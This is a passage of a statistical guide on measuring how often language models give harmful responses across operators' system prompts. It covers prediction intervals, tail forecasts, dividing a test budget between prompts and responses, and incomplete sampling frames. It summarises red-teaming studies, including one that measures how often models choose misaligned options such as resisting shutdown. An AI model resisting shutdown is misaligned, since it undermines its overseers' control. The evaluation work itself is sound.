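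Higgins and colleagues show that the mean alone can hide how much results vary. They compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results agreed closely, with 80 invented trials whose results varied widely. Both sets gave the same average effect and the same confidence interval. In another example, 14 studies compared how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switch between tasks. The confidence interval for the average difference was 0.19 to 0.53, entirely above zero, but Higgins and colleagues calculated a prediction interval for a new study of −0.01 to 0.74.

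The 95% is the success rate over many repetitions of the whole exercise, each with a new sample of prompts and a new interval. A particular interval can contain more than 95% of the population, or much less. If 13B's true τ were 1.3, which 15 prompts can't rule out, the interval from 4% to 65% would contain only about 86% of role prompts. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution for this reason, even when average coverage is close to 95%.

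### The average rate and the share above a limit

The 22% from the mixed model's intercept is the median rate, which is lower than the mean because the high rates lie further from it than the low ones. To get the mean, an analyst has to convert each prompt's log-odds to a rate before averaging. A computer can do this by drawing thousands of prompt effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.86, adding −1.29 to each, converting and taking the average. A shortcut called Gaussian quadrature needs only three points:

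| Prompt effect | Harm rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 τ below the median | 5.8% | 1/6 |
| At the median | 21.6% | 2/3 |
| 1.73 τ above the median | 55.0% | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 24.5%. The gap between median and mean is small here, but it grows when harms are rare and prompts differ a lot. With a median of 1% and a τ of 1.5, the mean is about 2.6%. If the model also includes random effects for requests, the analyst must average over those too.

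The same distribution gives the share of role prompts with a harm rate above a given limit. A harm rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, which is 1.29, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the median. In a normal distribution, 6.7% of prompts would be above that point. Under these attacks, 97% of role prompts would exceed the 5% limit that the developer set in the earlier invented example.

The 6.7% figure is calculated as if the median and τ were known exactly. Siemens and colleagues instead calculate the share from the t-distribution behind the prediction interval, which gives about 9% for 13B. They recommend reporting such shares alongside the interval because readers find them easier to use. In one of their examples, exercise programs for heart patients improved quality of life by 7.4 points on average, with a prediction interval from a 20-point improvement to a 5-point decline. From this they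 estimate a worthwhile benefit in 65% of comparable studies and meaningful harm in 2.6%. They also warn that τ² may be imprecise when data are limited, as it is with 15 prompts. A rough 95% interval for 13B's share above 50% runs from 1% to 25%.

Counting the tested prompts above the limit gives a similar answer here, 1 in 15, but it would be less accurate with only five responses per prompt. Observed rates vary more than true rates because they include sampling error, while partially pooled estimates vary less. With 50 responses per prompt, the standard deviations for 13B are 16.8 points for observed rates, 15.8 for true rates and 14.9 for pooled estimates. With five responses, observed rates would have a standard deviation of 24 points, so counting them would exaggerate the share of very harmful prompts. Pooled estimates would have a standard deviation of 10 points, so counting them would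 miss most of those prompts.

### How the assumed shape changes the tail

All these results assume that prompt effects are normally distributed on the log-odds scale. The table compares that assumption with three alternatives. Under all four, the middle half of system prompts have harm rates between about 13% and 33%, and the median rate is 21% or 22%.

| Distribution of prompts | Share above 50% | Share above 80% | Rate exceeded by 1 prompt in 1,000 |
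|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 5.4% | 0.03% | 75% |
| Normal on the log-odds scale | 6.7% | 0.09% | 80% |
| Two groups | 8.2% | 3.1% | 90% |
| Heavy-tailed | 9.4% | 1.9% | 99.8% |

The beta version draws each prompt's rate directly from a beta distribution between 0 and 100%, which makes the model for the counts beta-binomial. The heavy-tailed version replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often. In the two-group version, 97% of prompts follow a normal distribution and the other 3% have a harm rate of 90%.

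The four versions roughly agree on the share of prompts with a harm rate above 50%, but their estimates of the share above 80% differ by a factor of about 100. Out of 10,000 operators' prompts, the beta version predicts that 3 will have a harm rate above 80%, and the two-group version predicts about 300. A sample of 15 prompts is unlikely to show which version is right. It would contain no prompt above 80% about three times in four under the heavy-tailed version, and more than six times in ten under the two-group version.

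An analyst could avoid assuming a shape for the distribution. Higgins and colleagues point out that at least 95% of the values in any distribution lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For 13B, applying this on the log-odds scale gives harm rates from 0.6% to 93%, a range too wide to be useful.

Statisticians disagree about how much the wrong shape matters, partly because they have studied different quantities. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011) reviewed the evidence in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* and found little effect on the estimated fixed effects or variance. The main exception is the intercept, where the bias can be moderate to large and carries over to the average rate. They also fitted four shapes to blood pressure data from 1,378 women. The estimated effects of factors such as body mass index were nearly the same each time, but the histogram of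 the women's estimated random effects took on whichever shape they had assumed. If a developer fits a normal model, a bell-shaped histogram of the estimated prompt effects is therefore little evidence that the true effects are normally distributed.

Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, studied models that assume normally distributed random effects when the true distribution is a mixture of groups. Prediction errors grew, especially for clusters with little data, but the prediction intervals still had about the right coverage overall. Vu and colleagues are more willing than McCulloch and Neuhaus to use the estimated effects as a warning that the normal assumption may be wrong. They cite work showing that a histogram of these estimates can resemble the true distribution when clusters are large. Fifty responses per prompt may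 be enough for that, but 15 prompts are too few for a good histogram.

Both papers study clusters that have their own data, which limits the damage from assuming the wrong distribution. An untested prompt has no data, so its forecast comes entirely from the assumed distribution, and the papers' reassuring results don't extend to claims about the tail of that distribution.

### Learning the distribution from a large pool

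With hundreds or thousands of system prompts, an analyst can rely less on an assumed shape for the distribution. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates how a model's accuracy varies over a large pool of prompt templates, which are different ways of presenting the same test questions. Testing every template on every question would take a lot of compute, so PromptEval tests a small, balanced selection of the combinations. It then predicts the missing results with a logistic model in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal a template effect minus a question difficulty. Each template's estimated score combines its observed and predicted results, and sorting these scores gives the median and other quantiles.

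On the knowledge test MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated performance quantiles across 100 templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating the median often took only 200 answers in total, but extreme quantiles, which matter most to a safety team, took more. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the distribution over a given pool of templates, so their result resembles the mean over the tested prompts more than a forecast for a new customer. They leave open how to choose the pool.

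*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studied the extremes, and one of its experiments used system prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of them, combining 21 domains such as sales and medicine with 15 tones and different levels of detail. Under each prompt, the same model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The researchers recorded the probability p of that option and used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to try to forecast the highest p among up to 90,000.

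Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the sample. For each, calculate the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to much smaller fractions, such as 1 in 90,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums. For many distributions, the far tail has nearly this form even if the middle looks different. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, much as a mixed model fits one on the log-odds scale.

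On single questions, the tail method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal distribution. The normal distribution also underestimated the maximum, which is the more dangerous error, about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in four for the tail method. Jones and colleagues also forecast how many prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option, using samples in which none did. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11 with the tail method and more than 10,000 with the normal distribution.

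But a harm rate is an average over many requests, and averaging brought the two methods' errors closer together. For combined scores over ten questions, their typical errors were 0.07 and 0.06, though the normal distribution still underestimated the maximum about 80% of the time. The tail method also depends on only ten prompts, gives no margin of error, and assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. With a sample of 15, the ten highest prompts would be two-thirds of the data, so the line would describe the middle instead of the tail.

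The method also requires an accurate probability for each input, which takes many responses when harm is rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by altering a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often. It then reweights those responses by how likely the original model would have been to produce them. This can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. Each estimate covers one input, so an analyst would still need many system prompts to learn how they differ.

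In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare prompts in stages. They start with random prompts from a fully specified generator, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, and create variations of those prompts whose responses are at least as severe. They then repeat the process with a higher threshold. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, three stages reach behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but it has so far measured only excessively long and repetitive responses. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the choice of generator, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

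### Narrowing the interval with features of the prompt

Before testing a new customer's system prompt, a developer can usually record its role, its length, whether it gives the language model tools such as web search, and whether it contains safety instructions. If these features predict harm, adding them to the random-effects model as fixed effects reduces τ, the only part of the prediction interval that more testing can't reduce.

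If the features explain a share R² of the between-prompt variance, the interval shrinks to about √(1 − R²) of its former width. Explaining half the variance makes the interval about 29% narrower, and halving the width requires explaining 75%. Each added feature also makes the forecast's center less certain, which can cancel the gain when the sample is small. A feature also has to vary in the sample to be useful. Park and colleagues' role prompts all have 50 to 136 words, so they give little guidance about a prompt of 2,000 words.

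Grouping the 15 role prompts by type narrows the prediction interval for some new roles and widens it for others. Eight of the prompts are for technical jobs, such as Data Analyst and Backend Engineer. Their mean harm rate on 13B is 13.5%, compared with 37.1% for the other seven. If each group has its own mean and spread, the prediction interval for a new technical role is roughly 6% to 26%, much narrower than the 4% to 65% without grouping. For any other new role, the interval widens to roughly 8% to 79% because those seven prompts vary so much.

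But this grouping came from looking at the results, so it may fit by chance. On 7B, the difference is smaller and reversed, with the technical roles averaging 56% and the others 47%. Park and colleagues concluded that simple differences in role or surface content don't readily explain the variation.

A computer can also extract features from a prompt's text. PromptEval converts each template to an embedding, reduces it to 25 numbers, and uses those as predictors. Versions with such features generally estimated the distribution of scores better than the version without them. Simple features, such as the number of line breaks, did poorly on one of the three benchmarks, while embeddings worked on all of them. However, those templates were different ways of asking the same questions, and operators' prompts differ in much more than format.

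### Testing forecasts on prompts left out

A forecast can only be tested convincingly on a system prompt that was left out of the data used to make it. A common shortcut is to hold out a random tenth of all responses and predict those, but this makes the forecasts look far too good because the remaining data include other responses under the same system prompts. For 13B, the typical error is 5.4 points when estimating a tested prompt's rate from 50 responses and 16.4 points when predicting the rate for a new prompt. A developer who holds out individual responses measures an error close to 5.4 points and may mistake it for the error on a new prompt.

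A proper coverage check holds out whole prompts:

1. Remove every response under one system prompt.
2. Refit the model to the other prompts, repeating any step that used the results, such as choosing which features to include.
3. Simulate thousands of new prompts from the refitted model, allowing for the uncertainty in its mean and τ. For each, draw a true harm rate and then as many yes/no responses as the removed prompt had.
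4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the simulated observed rates, and note whether the removed prompt's observed rate falls inside it. If not, note whether it was too high or too low.
5. Put the prompt back and repeat the process for each of the others.
6. Compare the share of prompts inside their intervals with 95%, and report the average width of the intervals.

Step 3 simulates responses because the developer never observes the removed prompt's true rate. When the developer removes the Performance Engineer prompt, the prediction interval for a new prompt's true rate starts at about 5%, so the removed prompt's observed rate of 4% would count as a miss. But a prompt with a true rate of 6% or 7% can easily produce 2 harmful responses in 50. The interval for observed rates allows for this variation and includes 4%.

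In an approximate version of this check on 13B, the observed rates for 14 of the 15 role prompts (93%) fall inside their intervals. The exception is Philosophy Tutor, with an observed rate of 64% and an upper limit of about 60%. Fifteen prompts make a weak test, because intervals that contained only 80% of new prompts would still capture at least 14 of 15 about 17% of the time.

The next check removes whole families of prompts, because a new customer may have a kind of product the developer has never tested. In the earlier invented data, removing both companion apps would reduce the estimated τ to zero, and the forecast would be far from their 16% rates.

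Park and colleagues trained a classifier on 13B's activations under the default condition and personality prompts. Its average score had a correlation of 0.94 with the harm rates of those prompts, but only 0.61 with those of role prompts, which it had not seen. Training and testing on role prompts gave 0.85. The data behind the 0.94 figure were split by response, so the same prompts could appear in both training and testing. If taken at face value, a correlation of 0.94 would narrow prediction intervals by about 66%, while 0.61 would narrow them by only 21%. The lower figure is the better guide for a customer whose prompt belongs to a new family.

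The intervals without features pass a family check on these data. All five personality prompts, in their original wording, have harm rates between 6% and 38% on 13B, inside the interval of 4% to 65% calculated from the role prompts. The interval calculated from the five personality prompts is about 2% to 73%, which contains the harm rates of all 15 role prompts. An interval that wide is very unlikely to fail this check, so step 6 reports the width as well as the coverage.

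Intervals with good overall coverage can also fail consistently for one type of product. If companion apps make up 5% of the population, intervals that miss the harm rate of every companion app but contain the rate of every other product still have 95% coverage. Vu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in simulations, where the coverage of a standard type of interval varied widely from cluster to cluster. A developer with enough prompts can check for it by calculating coverage separately for each type of product.

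## How many system prompts to test and how many responses to sample from each

A developer planning a safety test usually has to divide a fixed budget between testing more system prompts and sampling more responses from each. Park and colleagues collected 750 responses from each model by sending 50 requests under each of 15 role prompts. The same number of responses could have covered 75 prompts with ten responses each, or 750 prompts with one each.

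### The same 750 responses, divided differently

A prompt's observed harm rate varies around the population mean with variance τ² + σ²/n, the between-prompt variance plus the sampling error from n responses. Averaging over C independently drawn prompts divides this by C:

variance of the mean = (τ² + σ²/n)/C = τ²/C + σ²/(Cn)

Cn is the total number of responses, so the last term is the same however the developer divides the 750 responses among prompts. The term τ²/C depends only on the number of prompts. The table uses Llama-2-13B's variance components on the probability scale, τ² = 0.0250 and σ² = 0.1620.

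| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 750 | 4.3 points |
| 15 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 75 | 10 | 750 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 750 | 1 | 750 | 1.6 points |

With 15 prompts, the standard error stays at or above 4.1 points however many responses are sampled. One response under each of 100 prompts estimates the mean as precisely as a total of 750 responses under 15 prompts. But Park and colleagues had only 51 eligible prompts, so testing 75 would have required a larger sampling frame.

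Psychologists face a similar choice between testing more participants and running more trials with each. In *How Many Participants?*, Jeff Miller (2023) used eight large reaction-time datasets to simulate experiments with the same total number of trials. For most of the 19 effects, testing many participants with few trials each gave more statistical power than testing few participants with many trials each. The best division depended on how each effect changed with practice, which isn't a concern for a language model that starts every conversation afresh.

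The design with 750 prompts collects only one yes/no response per prompt, which gives no information about how much prompts differ. If a quarter of the responses are harmful, every prompt might have a harm rate of 25%, or a quarter of the prompts might have a rate of 100% and the rest 0%. The developer would get a precise estimate of the mean harm rate but no prediction interval for a new customer.

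### Variation between requests

The table treats the requests as fixed, so its standard errors apply only to conclusions about Park and colleagues' 50 attacks. In the designs with fewer than 50 responses per prompt, each prompt gets a random selection of those attacks. If the conclusion should cover other attacks too, the variance needs the request term from the earlier additive model. With r different requests, each used equally often, it becomes

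variance of the mean = τ²/C + σ²(R)/r + σ²(rest)/(Cn)

Here σ²(rest) combines the prompt-by-request interaction with noise, so σ²(R) and σ²(rest) add up to σ². The upper limit calculated earlier for 13B's requests corresponds to a σ²(R) of about 0.10. At that limit, the three designs with 750 responses have standard errors of about 6, 4.9 and 4.5 points. Adding prompts can't reduce the error below 4.4 points, because the test still has only 50 requests.

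A developer can avoid this limit by using a new request for every response. Then r equals Cn, the two request terms add up to σ²/(Cn), and the standard errors return to 4.3, 2.3 and 1.6 points. But individual prompts become harder to compare, since one may have received more effective attacks than another.

Adding more prompts or requests cannot remove the error that comes from relying on a single judge. Anand calculated that, on the MT-Bench benchmark, two judges scoring 30 items would be as reliable as one judge scoring 77.

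### When a new prompt costs more than a response

The formula favors one response per prompt if prompts are free. In practice, somebody may have to find a realistic system prompt, remove confidential details and check that it works. Let c₁ be the cost of adding a prompt and c₂ the cost of generating and judging one response. A budget B then pays for B/(c₁ + c₂n) prompts. Substituting this for C gives

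variance of the mean = (c₁τ² + c₂σ² + c₂τ²n + c₁σ²/n)/B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on n. The first of these rises with n and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

n = √((c₁/c₂) × (σ²/τ²))

The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger budget should go toward more prompts, not more responses under each. If a vetted prompt costs as much as 20 responses, the best n for 13B is √(20 × 6.48), or about 11. The next table compares designs that each cost about as much as 1,050 responses, the cost of 15 prompts with 50 responses each.

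| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Total responses | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 42 | 210 | 3.7 points |
| 11 | 34 | 374 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 26 | 520 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 15 | 750 | 4.3 points |

Anything from 5 to 20 responses per prompt works almost as well as 11, so the developer needs only a rough idea of how much a prompt costs relative to a response. Fifty responses per prompt would be best only if a prompt cost as much as about 390 responses.

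*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to coding tests, where the choice is between adding problems and running each one again. The study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. Five runs per problem would be the best choice if adding a problem took about 88 times the resources of one run. If that ratio were ten times higher, five runs would make the confidence interval only 1.3% wider than under the best design, and if it were ten times lower, 9% wider.

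The best n also depends on how much the harm rate varies across prompts. If every prompt has a harm rate close to 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, σ²/τ² is about 400 and the best n is about 89. In the earlier invented example, where most products have a rate of 1% but companion apps have 16%, the ratio is about 10 and the best n is 14. Rare harms therefore need many responses per prompt only when they are about equally rare under every prompt.

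### When more responses stop helping

Miller, whose clustered standard error appeared earlier, worked out when it stops being useful to ask a model the same question again. If the model answers each question K times, the variance of the mean score is proportional to the variance between questions plus the noise variance divided by K. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average noise variance is 1/6. Relative to a single answer per question, the variance of the mean is

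(1 + 2/K)/3

Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller's rule is to stop adding answers once the noise variance divided by K, the number of answers per question, is much smaller than the variance between questions.

For system prompts, the same comparison is between σ²/n, the variance from sampling n responses per prompt, and τ², the variance between prompts. Ten responses per prompt reduce the variance of the 13B model's mean by 78% relative to one response, and 50 reduce it by 85%. No number of responses can reduce it by more than 87%. The limit was much lower for Zhou and colleagues' coding problems, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Repetition could narrow the median model's confidence interval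 by at most 14%.

Extra responses under a system prompt are more useful when they come from new requests, because rerunning a request averages out only the sampling noise, not the differences between requests. If requests are easy to obtain, ten requests run once each are better than five run twice.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being correct at temperature 1 is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above 1/2 becomes 1 and every chance below 1/2 becomes 0. This removes the noise but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers to each question can't reduce that variance.

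The mean can change too. If the chances at temperature 1 range evenly from one-third to 1, the average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero. In a safety test, a request with a 10% chance of a harmful response at the operator's temperature might never produce one at temperature zero, and the developer would record it as safe. Testing at temperature zero could also overstate the risk. Full compliance with harmful requests was least common at the highest of the four temperatures Larsen tested, possibly because the responses were less coherent. A developer should therefore test at the temperature that operators use.

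### Estimating the spread between prompts

A forecast for a new customer depends more on τ than on the mean. If harm rates are roughly normally distributed and the developer collects many responses under each prompt, the relative standard error is about √(2/(C − 1)) for τ² and about half that for τ. With fifteen prompts, these errors are about 38% and 19%. Reducing the error for τ to 10% takes about 50 prompts.

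Sampling fewer responses per prompt also leaves more sampling error to subtract from the observed spread. With n responses per prompt, this multiplies the relative error of the τ² estimate by 1 + σ²/(nτ²). If adding a prompt takes no effort beyond sampling its responses, the best number of responses per prompt for estimating τ² is σ²/τ², or about six for 13B. If adding a prompt takes as much effort as sampling 20 responses, the best number is about 20. The best numbers for estimating the mean are lower, at one and 11 respectively.

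### Finding a dangerous type of prompt

If a dangerous type of system prompt makes up a share q of the population, the chance that C randomly drawn prompts include none of that type is (1 − q)^C.

| Share of the population | Chance that 15 prompts include at least one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

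A test can include a dangerous prompt without revealing the harm. A companion app with a harm rate of 16% has about an 83% chance of producing at least one harmful response when sampled ten times. If such apps make up 5% of the population, the developer would need 72 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful response from one, compared with 59 just to include one. Even then, one harmful response is weak evidence of a high harm rate, because a prompt with a harm rate of 1% will also produce at least one in about 10% of such tests.

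By the same calculation, if none of C randomly drawn prompts is dangerous, the 95% upper limit on the share of dangerous prompts in the population is about 3/C. For 15 prompts, this gives 20%, while the exact figure is 18%. If all 750 responses under those 15 prompts were harmless, the developer could conclude that the average harm rate under the tested prompts is probably below 3/750, or 0.4%. But nearly a fifth of customers' prompts could still be dangerous.

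### Judging individual prompts

Deciding whether a particular prompt is safe takes many responses under that prompt. In the invented example, thirty are enough to tell most companion apps from ordinary products. If the developer flags every prompt with at least two harmful responses, they catch 96% of prompts with a 16% harm rate and wrongly flag about 4% of those with a 1% rate. Telling a harm rate of 4% from one of 6%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 1,300 responses per prompt.

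Recommendations for repeated testing are often designed for an easier task than measuring rare failures. Larsen suggests one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen aimed to match the most common label over many runs at least 97% of the time. By that standard, a request that the model complies with once in 20 attempts still counts as refused. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a request's failure rate settle after roughly 20 to 50 responses. But a request with a 1% failure rate has about a 60% chance of producing no failures in 50 responses, so a stable estimate of zero isn't good evidence of safety.

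### How the number of prompts limits statistical power

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose two types of product differ by 10 points in their mean harm rates, and prompts within each type vary as much as 13B's role prompts. The table gives the approximate power at the 5% significance level.

| Prompts of each type | Responses per prompt | Power |
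|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 20% |
| 15 | 50 | 35% |
| 15 | Unlimited | 39% |
| 75 | 10 | 85% |

With 15 prompts of each type, the developer would miss the difference more often than not, even with unlimited responses per prompt. Psychology experiments that show every participant the same pictures or words have the same problem. Adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be low when there are few pictures or words.

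For comparisons of two language models under the same prompts, Miller gives a sample-size formula. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ at the 5% level, with system prompts in place of questions, it is

C = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²(A)/n + σ²(B)/n)/δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between models A and B across prompts, and the other two variances are the within-prompt variances of the two models. For the two Llama models, ω² is about 0.082. Detecting an average difference of 10 points between them would take about 70 prompts with 50 responses each, or about 93 prompts with ten. The second design needs 930 responses per model instead of 3,500. Halving the difference to 5 points would quadruple the number of prompts.

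### What a pilot study can provide

These formulas require variances that the developer doesn't know before testing. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the factors expected to vary in deployment. In his simulations, this kind of analysis identified the most useful change to the design every time under the standard assumptions. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem. Miller advises sampling whole clusters when estimating variances from part of a data set. A pilot for system prompts should therefore include several responses under each selected prompt.

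A small pilot is a better guide to the number of responses per prompt than to the number of prompts. The best n changes only with the square root of σ²/τ², and moderate errors in n hardly matter. The required number of prompts, however, is proportional to the variance of the observed rates. Suppose ten pilot prompts with 11 responses each give a variance of 0.0397, the value expected for 13B. A standard error of 2.5 points would then require 0.0397/0.025², or about 64 prompts. But with ten pilot prompts, there is about a 20% chance that the true variance is at least two-thirds higher, so a cautious developer would plan for about 106 prompts.

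A pilot can also miss a dangerous type of system prompt. If a type makes up 5% of the population, a pilot of ten prompts has a 60% chance of including none of that type, and its estimate of τ² could then be far too low. Whatever the estimate, the developer should still calculate how many prompts are needed to find such a type.

### Moving the budget during the test

If harm rates vary more within some types of prompt than others, the developer can test more prompts of those types. The classic rule is Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). On 13B, the observed harm rates of the eight technical roles have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, compared with 16.5 for the other seven roles. If each group made up half of the population, the rule would divide 60 prompts into 16 technical roles and 44 others.

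With 50 responses per prompt, that division would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for 30 prompts of each type and 2.2 for 60 prompts drawn without regard to type. Most of the gain comes from fixing the number of prompts of each type, but these figures are optimistic because the prompts were grouped after looking at the results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped questions by how much another model's answers varied. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced the mean squared error to 91% of that from simple random sampling, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 84%.

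*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard deviations are unknown in practice, and estimating them uses part of the same budget. This is especially a problem when harms are rare. A prompt with a harm rate of 5% has a 60% chance of producing no harmful responses in ten, which makes its standard deviation appear to be zero. A developer who applied the rule literally would then stop testing that prompt. Setting a minimum number of responses per prompt and prompts per type prevents this.

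*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that divides a budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and narrows the confidence interval when repeated runs agree. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The method suits tasks that a model always passes or always fails, and would help less with requests that succeed only occasionally.

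Adaptive methods can also leave some test items unsampled. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* describes a method that chooses each new test item based on earlier results. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method had sampled only 26% of the items after using as many responses as there were items, and 76% after three times as many. Until the method samples an item, that item's contribution to the estimate comes entirely from the prior.

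Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, use adaptive testing to find failures rather than to estimate an average. They sent 5,694 requests from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small models, first five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run.

| Result | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
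| Unsafe responses, 150 per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with no failure in the first 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, requests that failed at least once in the 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures found by retesting the riskiest 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Five responses per request were enough to estimate the average, but missed many requests that could produce a failure. To find these, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the first five responses and the wording of the requests, then used it to rank the requests that had not yet failed. Retesting the top 10% found 2.54 times as many hidden failures as retesting a random 10% would for Qwen, and 1.87 times as many for Gemma. Choosing the requests most similar to ones that had already failed did nearly as well, with ratios of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma.

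About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low ranking doesn't show that a request is safe. Some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes, since one flagged response in 150 was enough to count a request as a failure, and the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a validation sample. The study ranked requests, so it doesn't show that a classifier could rank system prompts equally well. A developer would also have far fewer system prompts to train the classifier on.

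The same two-stage approach could still be useful for system prompts. The developer could test many prompts with about ten responses each, then sample more responses under the prompts that produced a harmful response or resemble ones that did. But the second-stage prompts are not a random sample, so pooling all the responses would give risky prompts too much weight and exaggerate the mean harm rate.

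### A short planning procedure

1. Define the target population and decide whether the test should estimate the mean, forecast a new prompt's rate, find dangerous types or check individual prompts.
2. Draw at least ten prompts at random for a pilot, and send about ten different requests under each at the temperature operators use. Estimate τ² and σ².
3. Estimate the cost of a prompt relative to a response and calculate n. If the test also has to estimate τ, use a somewhat larger n.
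4. Calculate the number of prompts needed for the desired standard error, allowing for the pilot's uncertainty. Compare it with 3 divided by the smallest share of dangerous prompts that the test should detect, and use the larger number.
5. Use as many different requests as possible, and have more than one judge label at least part of the sample.
6. Reserve part of the budget for retesting suspicious prompts, and leave those extra responses out of the estimate of the mean.
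7. If the budget can't cover enough prompts, restrict the conclusion to fewer types of product before collecting the data.

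## When the tested system prompts do not represent those in use

The sample sizes in the last section assume that the developer draws system prompts at random from the population the conclusion covers. In practice, the developer draws from a sampling frame, such as customer records or a public collection, which usually leaves out some of the prompts in use. Some operators don't let the developer read their prompts, and some of next year's operators haven't written theirs yet.

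### The error from an incomplete frame

Suppose the frame covers a share a of the target population. The population mean is then

population mean = a × covered rate + (1 − a) × uncovered rate

A random sample from the frame estimates only the covered rate. Subtracting the population mean from it gives the frame error:

frame error = (1 − a) × (covered rate − uncovered rate)

If the frame covers 70% of the population at a harm rate of 2%, and the other 30% has a rate of 10%, the population mean is 1.4 + 3.0, or 4.4%. The developer's estimate will center on 2%, 2.4 points too low. This error doesn't depend on the number of tested prompts, so drawing more from the frame won't reveal it.

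Sampling more prompts from the frame makes the confidence interval more misleading. If harm rates within the frame have a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval from 15 prompts extends up to about 4.8%, which happens to include the true mean. The interval narrows to 1.0–3.0% with 100 prompts and 1.7–2.3% with 1,000, and both of these exclude the true mean. Prediction intervals have a similar problem because they omit the variance between the two parts of the population. The 8-point gap between the parts adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 8², or 13.4 squared points, to the between-prompt variance. If each part has a standard deviation of 5 points, the population's standard deviation is 6.2 points, but a sample from the frame will reflect only the 5 points within it.

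When the uncovered rate is unknown, the developer can still bound the population mean by setting that rate to 0% and then to 100%. The table does this for a covered rate of 2%. The last column shows the uncovered rate at which the population mean would reach the 5% limit from the earlier invented example.

| Share covered | Bounds on the population mean | Uncovered rate that brings the mean to 5% |
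|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% to 3.0% | Impossible |
| 95% | 1.9% to 6.9% | 62% |
| 90% | 1.8% to 11.8% | 32% |
| 70% | 1.4% to 31.4% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.0% to 51.0% | 8% |

The gap between the bounds equals the uncovered share, and sampling error in the covered rate widens it further. The bounds are often too wide to use directly, but the developer can use the last column to consider whether the missing prompts could plausibly average a specific rate, which is 12% at 70% coverage. A developer who is confident that they average no more than 20% can narrow the range to between 1.4% and 7.4%. The covered share has to come from data outside the sampling frame, such as a count of all conversations, including those in products whose prompts the developer can't read.

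A few prompts from the uncovered part improve the estimate more than many from the frame. If the rates for ten of them also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated mean rate for the uncovered part has a standard error of 1.6 points. The uncovered part makes up only 30% of the population, so this contributes 0.3 × 1.6, or about 0.5 points, of uncertainty to the overall mean.

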